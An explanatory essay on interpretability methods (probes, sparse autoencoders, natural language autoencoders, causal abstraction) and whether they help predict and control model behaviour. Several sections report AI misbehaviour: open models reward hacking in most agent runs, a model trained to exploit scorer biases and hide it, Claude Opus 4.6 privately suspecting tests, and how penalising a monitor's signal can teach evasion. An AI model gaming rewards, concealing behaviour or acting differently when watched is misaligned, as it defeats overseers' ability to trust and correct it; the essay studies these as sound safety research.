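In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) thinks that people have given up on the ambitious programme too early, though this is his personal view and not that of OpenAI's team. He compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements and slowly pieces together a sketchy and possibly misleading picture. With a debugger, the same programmer can look at everything at once and often finds several wrong assumptions in the first minute. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most where two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming (behaving well only to get its way later).

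He also worries about safety methods that work for no known reason. If a programmer fixes a fault by switching settings on and off until it disappears, it can easily come back. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who understands why a method works has a better chance of knowing which changes will break it.

Gao rejects the complaint that ambitious interpretability work gives researchers no reliable feedback. He proposes replacing a model's activations with the ones predicted from a written explanation, then checking whether the model still performs. A year later, Goodfire's simulation test did this for one neuron at a time. For circuits, he proposes disabling everything outside the supposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers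 have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could cite it as evidence that the goal is far away.

Gao's evidence of progress is that he and his colleagues can now use half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours about as complex as the one in the 2022 study. As he acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained new networks to be sparse. In the medium term, he hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. Even that may be some way off, judging by the title of *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, a January 2026 post that links to his essay.

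A commenter on the essay questioned what Gao could mean by "fully understand". If it means that some person can answer any question about the model, the goal looks unattainable, because a model inherits more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head. Letting the person take one question at a time, for as long as they like, doesn't remove the problem, because to be certain of an answer they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been hopeful about that but lost confidence because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the rest of the circuit. The commenter also found it unclear why work with this weaker goal would still be called ambitious.

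This seems right about certainty, but engineers aren't certain about large programs either. They manage because they can usually find the relevant part, and the rest of the program mostly doesn't interfere with it. It is an open question whether a trained network allows the same. Another reader of Gao's essay, a mathematician, described one way it might not. Researchers might find a correct explanation for each small region of possible inputs but none that holds for all of them. The shop would then have one explanation of how the network handles refunds in dollars and another for furniture, but couldn't tell which, if either, applies to a customer who writes in Portuguese.

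## Does looking inside make behaviour more predictable?

The shop may not need a full explanation of its assistant to know what will happen to that customer. An internal signal that reliably accompanies wrong decisions might be enough. How hard that signal is to find depends on what the shop wants to predict. It might want to detect, during a conversation, that the assistant is doing something unwanted, such as accepting a made-up story about a manager. It might want to forecast how the assistant will behave on unfamiliar inputs, such as which customers will get money they shouldn't. It might also want to forecast how next month's training will change the assistant. Most of the good results so far are in detection. Detection is also the easiest of these tasks, because the model has already done much of its work by the time anyone has to judge it.

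### How a probe works

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect a few thousand prompts, label each as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the residual stream at one layer. If *x* is a recorded vector, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

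The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so *p* can serve as a probability. If *w* · *x* + *b* is 2, *p* is about 0.88, and if it is −2, *p* is about 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce −log *p* on the harmful prompts and −log(1 − *p*) on the harmless ones, without changing the model. An even simpler method is to average the activations for each group and use the difference between the averages as *w*. Either way, the result resembles a neuron without a writing vector.

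Whoever uses the probe picks a threshold, say 0.9, and treats any score above it as a hit. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Probes take very little extra compute, since the model has to compute *x* anyway. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not be using it.

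### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features were easier to fool than probes that could use any direction in the model's activations. The team had expected the opposite, because if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really works with, probes built from those features should be harder to fool.

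The researchers trained both sorts of probe to spot harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using activations from layer 20. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar inputs, they used 3,850 examples from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent rewrites, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

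The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the real ones. This lowered AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data, so some of the information the probe needed was missing from the SAE's reconstructions.

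The SAE did help in one way, by exposing quirks in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups was for question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar quirks from the data, which presumably helped the plain probe too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could spot such quirks about as well. They also found no way of combining SAE probes with ordinary ones that consistently beat the ordinary ones alone.

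Smith and colleagues note that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. They became unsure whether an ideal SAE should win this comparison at all. The probe also detects a property of the prompt, not of the model's behaviour. The label stays "harmful" whether the model refuses or complies, so a score of 0.999 can't be used to predict which it will do.

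### Predicting mistakes from a mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer is right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. In one, which is similar to the refund rule, the prompt gives a price range and an item's price, and the model has to say whether the price falls inside the range. Earlier research had found that the model does this with a simple mechanism: it checks the price against the lower and upper limits, then combines the results.

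Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts by locating the part of the residual stream that holds one of these intermediate results. The researchers search for a set of directions such that swapping their contents between two prompts changes the answer in the way the mechanism implies. To judge a new prompt, they run the model on it and record that part of the stream. They paste the recorded part into the model's processing of *k* other prompts that it is known to answer correctly, leaving everything else in those runs as it was. The score is

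(number of runs in which the answer comes out as the mechanism implies) / *k*.

If the pasted value works in many different settings, the model probably computed it in the usual way, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right. If the value works only occasionally, the model probably reached its answer some other way.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign in prices with a lira sign, and chose changes that made the model less accurate. Some of the resulting AUROCs are below (for confidence, whichever version of the score did best).

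| Change to the prompts | Model's own confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name: names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam: distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following: longer input | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

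Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its lead was wide where researchers knew the mechanism well, but slight on the exam questions, where they knew little more than how models handle the multiple-choice format.

The ordinary probe in the first row had scored 0.955 before the currency sign changed. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent also did extremely well on familiar data, and it kept working on unfamiliar data. The scores on familiar data couldn't have shown which probe would fail. Huang and colleagues propose that a feature stays reliable when the model uses it to reach the answer, and their results fit this fairly well. The exceptions included some features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly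 even when it makes a mistake later.

This is evidence that understanding a mechanism helps with prediction, and the method needs no examples of wrong answers. But it is still less useful for prediction than reading `can_approve`. Someone has to propose the mechanism first. The method then estimates whether an answer is right, but not what the answer will be. It also requires running the model on the prompt first, plus *k* more times, so the shop couldn't use it to list next year's mistakes.

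### Catching a model that games its score

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted, as the boat in Clark's example did. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) reward hacked in 50–96% of runs on three common benchmarks for agents, depending on the model and the test. Goodfire's category is much broader than breaking into a grading server. It includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word when told to solve the problem.

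Goodfire found an internal signal for this by subtracting averages, using short synthetic examples of code. To check what the signal stood for, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who build computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by using a faint pattern to hide the information it would need later. Neither has much in common with the code examples except cheating, so the signal seems to stand for something fairly general.

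Probes built on this signal caught hacks that another language model missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and they worked well on data outside the set Goodfire trained them on. But the evidence doesn't justify the word "know" in the title, because a direction that responds to an article about rigged speed tests might also respond when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it, or when a user asks for a summary of that article. The high rate of hacking also matters. If three-quarters of runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 75% of the time, so the harder test is whether a detector avoids flagging honest work.

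Probes are also less useful when the cheating is obvious. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment on hacks that anyone can confirm from the output. Most of the hacks that emerged in training were crude and obvious. Subtle hacks, for which a probe would have been useful, almost never appeared, so training had no chance to reinforce them. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were less crude, and Goodfire is surely right that some models now hide what they are doing. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and when a problem is hidden, investigators often don't know what to look for.

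### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, are an attempt to get around this. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is English text. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study, which the researchers train for different jobs.

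1. They run the model on some text and record the residual stream at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Call this vector *x*. They scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At one place in the prompt, *x* (suitably scaled up) stands where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, *z*.
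3. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one where *x* came from, reads *z* and nothing else. From its activations at the last token, it produces a guess, *x̂*.
4. The error is |*x* − *x̂*|². Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which means that it writes several descriptions of the same *x*, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely.

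If both copies start out unmodified, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So before the main training, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many snippets of text and guess what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. They then trained both copies on these guesses.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

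FVE = 1 − (average of |*x* − *x̂*|²) / (average of |*x* − *x̄*|²),

where *x̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered *x̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The guesses from Opus 4.5 got the system to 0.3 or 0.4, and the main training took it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description *z* can score well without being true or even readable. In early runs without the guesses, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their scores kept rising. The finished NLAs' descriptions do seem to carry information through the ordinary meaning of their words, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little. However, an NLA writes around 500 tokens to describe a single token's activation, which takes too much compute to run on everything a model does.

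### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred from slight cues that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some faulty training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they found such examples.

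In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graphs showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and that these outweighed the features for the tool's result.

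The most important finding for prediction is that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning in the example never mentioned a possible test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

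To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work by Anthropic's staff, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

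Nobody can check directly what a model suspects, so the researchers changed things that should raise or lower its suspicion. When they added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and when they subtracted it, the measure fell. When they rewrote prompts to sound more like real users, the measure fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations. This suggests that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but the percentages mean little, partly because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. The experiments also didn't measure how Opus 4.6 would have behaved without the suspicion.

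The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. In one case, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description mentioned this plan. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts.

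A final test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases of the system that scores its answers, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause of the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. But the scoring system never appeared in the output of NLAs taken from a later layer, and agents that could search the right part of the training data found the cause without an NLA.

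### Fluent and false

The descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, among the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text in front of the model, 64% of those about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about a particular person or thing and 24% of those about a detail. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Anthropic's researchers therefore read for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They developed these habits on claims that a reader can check against the text, and it is unknown whether the habits work equally well for claims about what a model suspects or intends.

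The same post describes an experiment that is harder to explain away, using NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one NLA, Claude was asked to supply false initial guesses. After the main training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA became less truthful during training, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

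Descriptions that contain false statements can still rebuild a vector well, probably partly because the last paragraph usually quotes the final word of the text, which Claude got right even when it made up the rest. An NLA trained on those last paragraphs alone reached 0.67. The false statements may also carry information because they are false in a regular way. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for lentil soup" whenever a customer asked for more than $200, and the reconstructor learned the pairing, the description would score very well despite being useless to a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

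A 7-billion-parameter model with a small training set may be a poor guide to Opus 4.6, whose NLA was far more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased with training in three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Rewarding descriptions for more than rebuilding a single activation curbed this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims. Scores on all their tests, which include detecting when a model has made something up without saying so, improved early in training, but some later got worse.

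For now it makes sense to treat a description as a lead that needs checking. The account of the Russian replies is convincing because somebody then found the bad data, and the account of the calculator because a different method gave the same result.

### After more training

Finding the faulty data explained what training had done. Predicting what training will do is harder, and there is less evidence on it. Researchers have had some success using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery, to predict from training data how a model's character will change.

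A more modest aim is a detector that still works after the model has changed. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any hacks that a model had produced. The monitor summarises the activations as a few numbers and tracks how they change as the model writes. Further training then made the model hack more, and the unchanged monitor detected this and located where it happened. This helps developers who can't rebuild every detector after every update. However, the monitor only detected the hacking once it occurred and did not predict that this round of training would cause it.

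### What source code does and doesn't guarantee

Prediction has a limit even in ordinary software. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

The refund rule shows why. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever approves a $500 refund. For any program *P*, we could then write a new program that runs *P* and approves a $500 refund if and only if *P* finishes. Checking the new program would tell us whether *P* finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

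The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A particular program may still be analysable, as `can_approve` is, and so may a particular model. A model with fixed weights and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many inputs. Checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different messages of 1,000 tokens. An agent that can run code and write files without limit is closer to a general program, but even then the theorem rules out only a universal checker, and a proof about that particular agent may still be possible.

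Having the source code isn't always enough to predict what a program will do either. The code of a cryptographic hash function is short and public, but its designers intended its output to be impossible to guess without running it. Engineers can predict most software because they write it to be predictable, whereas ordinary training scores only a model's outputs, not whether its internal workings are predictable. This difference is a better reason than Rice's theorem to expect models to be hard to predict.

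### A monitor around the model

Suppose the shop now has a good probe for customers who are manipulating its assistant. It might use the probe like this:

```
if manipulation_probe(activations) > 0.9:
    send_to_manager(conversation)
```

These two lines are ordinary software, so an engineer can read them, change 0.9 to 0.8 and see the change in a diff. But the engineer can't tell from them which customers will push the score above 0.9, because that depends on the trained model and the examples used to build the probe. The assistant is still as easy to manipulate as before. The shop reads part of the model's internals and then acts on the conversation, so this is better-informed supervision rather than control from the inside.

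Better supervision is very useful. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve manipulation, and that the probe catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 1,089 conversations, of which only about 8% are real cases. That is far too inaccurate for a final verdict, but a manager or a slower AI system now has to read only about a hundredth of the conversations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends roughly this arrangement, with probes that need very little compute as a first layer and closer investigation of whatever they flag. The team considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, so it would rather gather evidence about one suspicious action than try to prove that a model never misbehaves. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools but doesn't yet trust them as a primary line of defence.

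Training the assistant until the probe stops firing could backfire. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The shop could instead try to change the assistant's decision directly, by acting on the direction that the probe reads. This may not work, because the probe's training only required that direction to correlate with manipulation, and the assistant may be making its decision somewhere else.

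## Does understanding a mechanism give control over it?

Understanding a mechanism and controlling it are separate abilities. People understand a mechanism to the extent that they can correctly predict how its behaviour would change if its parts or inputs were different. They control a behaviour to the extent that they can produce it on purpose, reliably and without changing much else. An astronomer can understand the tides without being able to change them, and someone who knows where to hit an old television to fix the picture may not know why that works.

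### What an explanation promises

This definition of understanding follows the philosopher James Woodward. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out, an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". One example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

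*E* = λ / (2πε₀*r*),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. If you double the charge, the field doubles. If you move twice as far away, it halves. Coulomb's law, from which the formula follows, also gives the field for a wire that somebody has bent into a loop. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

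Each of these answers describes an intervention, so a good explanation already lists changes that would work if somebody could make them. *Causation and Manipulability*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, starts from the idea that if *C* really causes *E*, then changing *C* in the right way changes *E*. A barometer's needle and storms usually go together because air pressure drives both, so turning the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. In a drug trial, patients may recover because somebody treated them, even if the drug itself does nothing. Philosophers in this tradition therefore ask for a "surgical" change, which affects *E* only through *C*.

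An engineer needs more than an explanation of a mechanism to control it. There may be no practical way to make the change, just as we understand how the moon causes tides but can't move the moon. Customers who rent a model over the internet often can't edit its activations because the provider doesn't let them. The change may also be too coarse. Suppose a shop learns that a feature representing loyal customers pushes its assistant towards approving refunds. This is little help if the smallest workable edit to the feature reverses half of all refund decisions. An explanation of refunds also may not cover the feature's other effects, such as how warmly the assistant greets people, so the engineer may discover those only after making the edit.

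An explanation also holds only over some range of conditions, which Woodward calls its invariance. A spring's force is proportional to how far you stretch it, until you stretch it too far and it breaks. Likewise, an account of a network may be correct for the activations the network ordinarily produces but wrong for the ones someone editing the network wants to force on it.

### Two copies of one number

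Suppose a very simple version of the shop's model stores the size of a refund request, in hundreds of dollars, in two coordinates of its residual stream, *x*₁ and *x*₂. For a request of $220, both are 2.2. The part of the model that makes the decision computes

score = 2 − *x*₁

and approves the refund if the score is zero or more. Nothing uses *x*₂.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know this and trains a probe to read the amount. Any weighted average of the two coordinates reads it perfectly, and common training methods would split the weight evenly, giving *p* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. If the researcher now changes *x*₂ from 2.2 to 1.5, the probe's reading drops to 1.85, but the model still sends the customer to a manager. Making the same change to *x*₁ instead also lowers the reading to 1.85, but this time the customer gets the money.

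A more accurate probe can be less useful for changing what the model does. Suppose both copies are slightly noisy, and the errors in *x*₁ are typically three times as large because that coordinate also picks up some unrelated information. The most accurate probe weights each copy by one over the square of its typical error, so it uses *p* = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ and reads mostly from the copy that the model ignores. The researcher wants the model to treat a $220 request as if it were for $150, and pushes the stream along the probe's direction until the probe reads 1.5. This lowers *x*₂ to about 1.43 but *x*₁ only to about 2.11, which is still over the limit, so the customer still has to see the manager.

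Here the researcher could solve the puzzle in a minute by changing one coordinate at a time. A real model has thousands of directions to try, and some copies may be backups that matter only when another copy fails. The spare copy may also be used for something else. If a later part of the model used *x*₂ to write "your refund of $220", a researcher who changed both copies to be safe would get a reply with the wrong amount.

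### A readable signal that moved nothing

Walsh and Barkett (2026) may have found a real case of this in *Representation Without Control*. They started from the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk when their losses exist only on paper, hoping to win the money back, and less when their losses are final. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents the difference between open and settled outcomes, and whether it uses that difference when it gambles.

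To find the signal, they wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was still open, recorded the residual stream at layer 18, and subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction. On new prompts, the prompt with the settled outcome scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs about casinos and investments. On prompts written by a different model, DeepSeek, it scored higher in 93% of 28 pairs and 75% of 12 pairs.

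Walsh and Barkett then added this direction to the last token's stream at layer 18 while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. They tested 648 prompts at several strengths, with positive values pushing towards "settled" and negative ones towards "still open". If Gemma's wagers depended on the direction, opposite pushes should have moved them in opposite ways. But a push of +50 raised the average wager by 7.24 francs, and −50 raised it by 11.80. The median change was zero at every strength.

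Without the steering test, the signal would have looked important, because an increase of one standard deviation in it went with a wager about 84 francs higher. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the prompts, such as topic and the size of the sums, this fell to about 5 francs, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The signal seemed to track the wager without affecting it.

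This is a single null result from one layer of one model, with a push at one token position. A push at other layers, or at every token, might do more. Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals for the steering effects, so there could be a weak effect. About a quarter of the prompts also dropped out at each strength because one of the two answers being compared contained no usable numbers. In a rougher check, in which Gemma only had to label each scenario, a push of +100 raised the share of "realized" labels from 14% to 20% and a push of −100 lowered it to 12%, so the direction does have some effect.

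The null result is also hard to interpret. Gemma might base its wagers on another copy of the same information, as the toy model does. Or its wagers might not depend on whether an outcome is settled, in which case no direction for that concept could have changed them. The second explanation is quite likely, since the 25 models tested with prompts alone did not, as a group, show the human pattern.

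### Control without understanding

In the eighteenth century, the English farmer Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened unusually fast. He chose which animals would mate, looked at the lambs and chose again, about a hundred years before Gregor Mendel published the first laws of heredity. Breeders still get much of what they want this way, but they also get traits they didn't select for. Chickens that grow very fast, for example, often have bad legs.

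Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, resembles this. The shop could collect a few thousand conversations in which staff applied a limit of $150, train the assistant on them, and probably get an assistant that mostly applies the new limit. It could also write the limit into the prompt. Nobody has to know where in the model the limit is, or whether the model has a single limit at all. This kind of control can be strong and take little effort, but the shop can't answer what-if questions without testing them. For example, it would need another test to learn whether retraining also made the assistant less generous about late deliveries.

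So a successful change is poor evidence of understanding. More surprisingly, this remains true when somebody has acted on a precisely identified part.

### Breaking parts and watching

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They used a simulation that gives the state of each of the processor's 3,510 transistors at every moment.

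The two neuroscientists removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, because the transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and the games happen to need different ones as they start. The usual logic of such experiments would wrongly label some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", although the program for Donkey Kong is in the game cartridge, not on the chip.

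Recording the chip's activity was no more informative than breaking parts of it. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly connected to that brightness.

Electrical engineering students learn a different account of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, and saves the result. An engineer can say how each module's output depends on its input, and can therefore answer questions about values, such as what would happen if a register held 7 instead of 5. Removing a transistor is a valid intervention and correctly shows what would happen without that transistor, but it doesn't answer those questions about values.

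Unlike a microprocessor, a neural network holds whatever program it has in its weights, so interpretability researchers are at least looking in the right place. Jonas and Kording also think they would have learned more from their experiments if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and researchers can do something similar with a language model by varying one word of a prompt. Even so, the Donkey Kong mistake is easy to make with language models.

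Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much a demonstration like this establishes. In a much smaller model, Yavuz identified 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. These results might suggest that the 12 neurons store knowledge about capitals.

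Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, which had almost no effect. The values barely changed from question to question, so they can't have carried much information about any particular city. Other parts of the model had come to depend on them as a steady background signal, and zeroing the neurons removed it. Zeroing neurons can therefore stop a model from doing something even if those neurons have nothing specifically to do with it.

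A second experiment used riddles that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons while a model answered the easy question about the film's main character, then pasted those values in while the model processed the riddle. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model now preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, and this never happened with random neurons. The 12 neurons clearly carried something more specific, but pasting in values from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer, so some of the effect was disruption.

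Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In one of the models, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* riddle. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. A researcher who had found only one of the two could have called it *the* mechanism.

### When does a program match a network?

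Interpretability researchers have a stricter test, which compares a network with a simple program that might describe it. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this as a foundation for the whole field and shows that many of its methods are versions of the same idea. Suppose the shop's refund policy also has a time limit, and somebody proposes that the assistant works like this:

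```
small = amount <= 200
recent = days_since_purchase <= 30
approve = small and recent
```

The program refuses a request for $250 after 10 days and another for $90 after 60 days. If it runs on the $250 request but `small` is given the value it had for the $90 request, both conditions are true and the program approves. An interchange intervention tests whether the network does the same. A researcher records the activations that supposedly hold `small` while the network processes the $90 request, pastes them into its run on the $250 request, and checks whether it approves too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers score a proposed program by the share of such swaps on which the program and the network give the same output, and that a score of 100% is an exact match.

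The swap is more informative than a deletion because it uses only values that the network produces, and because the program must predict a specific result, here an approval that neither request would get by itself. We can use a program that passes many such tests to answer many what-if questions, which is what Woodward requires of an explanation.

But several different programs can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", among other ways. The researchers tried only two candidate programs and found 159 ways of matching program variables to neurons that scored 100%, including at least one for each program.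 They then started from parts of the network instead and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average.

In these experiments, looking for the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case in which two minimal explanations are mirror images under a symmetry of the model, so no simplicity criterion could distinguish them.

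It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on several logic tasks at once, the number fell, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks. Yavuz's separate subsets suggest that the problem still occurs in language models, at least for small groups of neurons.

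A match between a network and a program can also be misleading. A variable may lie along a direction instead of in particular neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations before comparing them with the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every program. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching a program that completes the sentence about Mary and John. These models had learned nothing, so the score came from the translation.

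Allowing only linear translations avoids this, but then the test assumes that models store their variables linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. More encouragingly, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so we can learn something about the network from a match that needs only a simple translation.

Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in the field, lists several that the ordinary practice of pasting activations depends on, including that the parts being studied account for every causal path and that pasting doesn't activate a dormant one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that the evidence can narrow the possible explanations to a class, but not to a single one.

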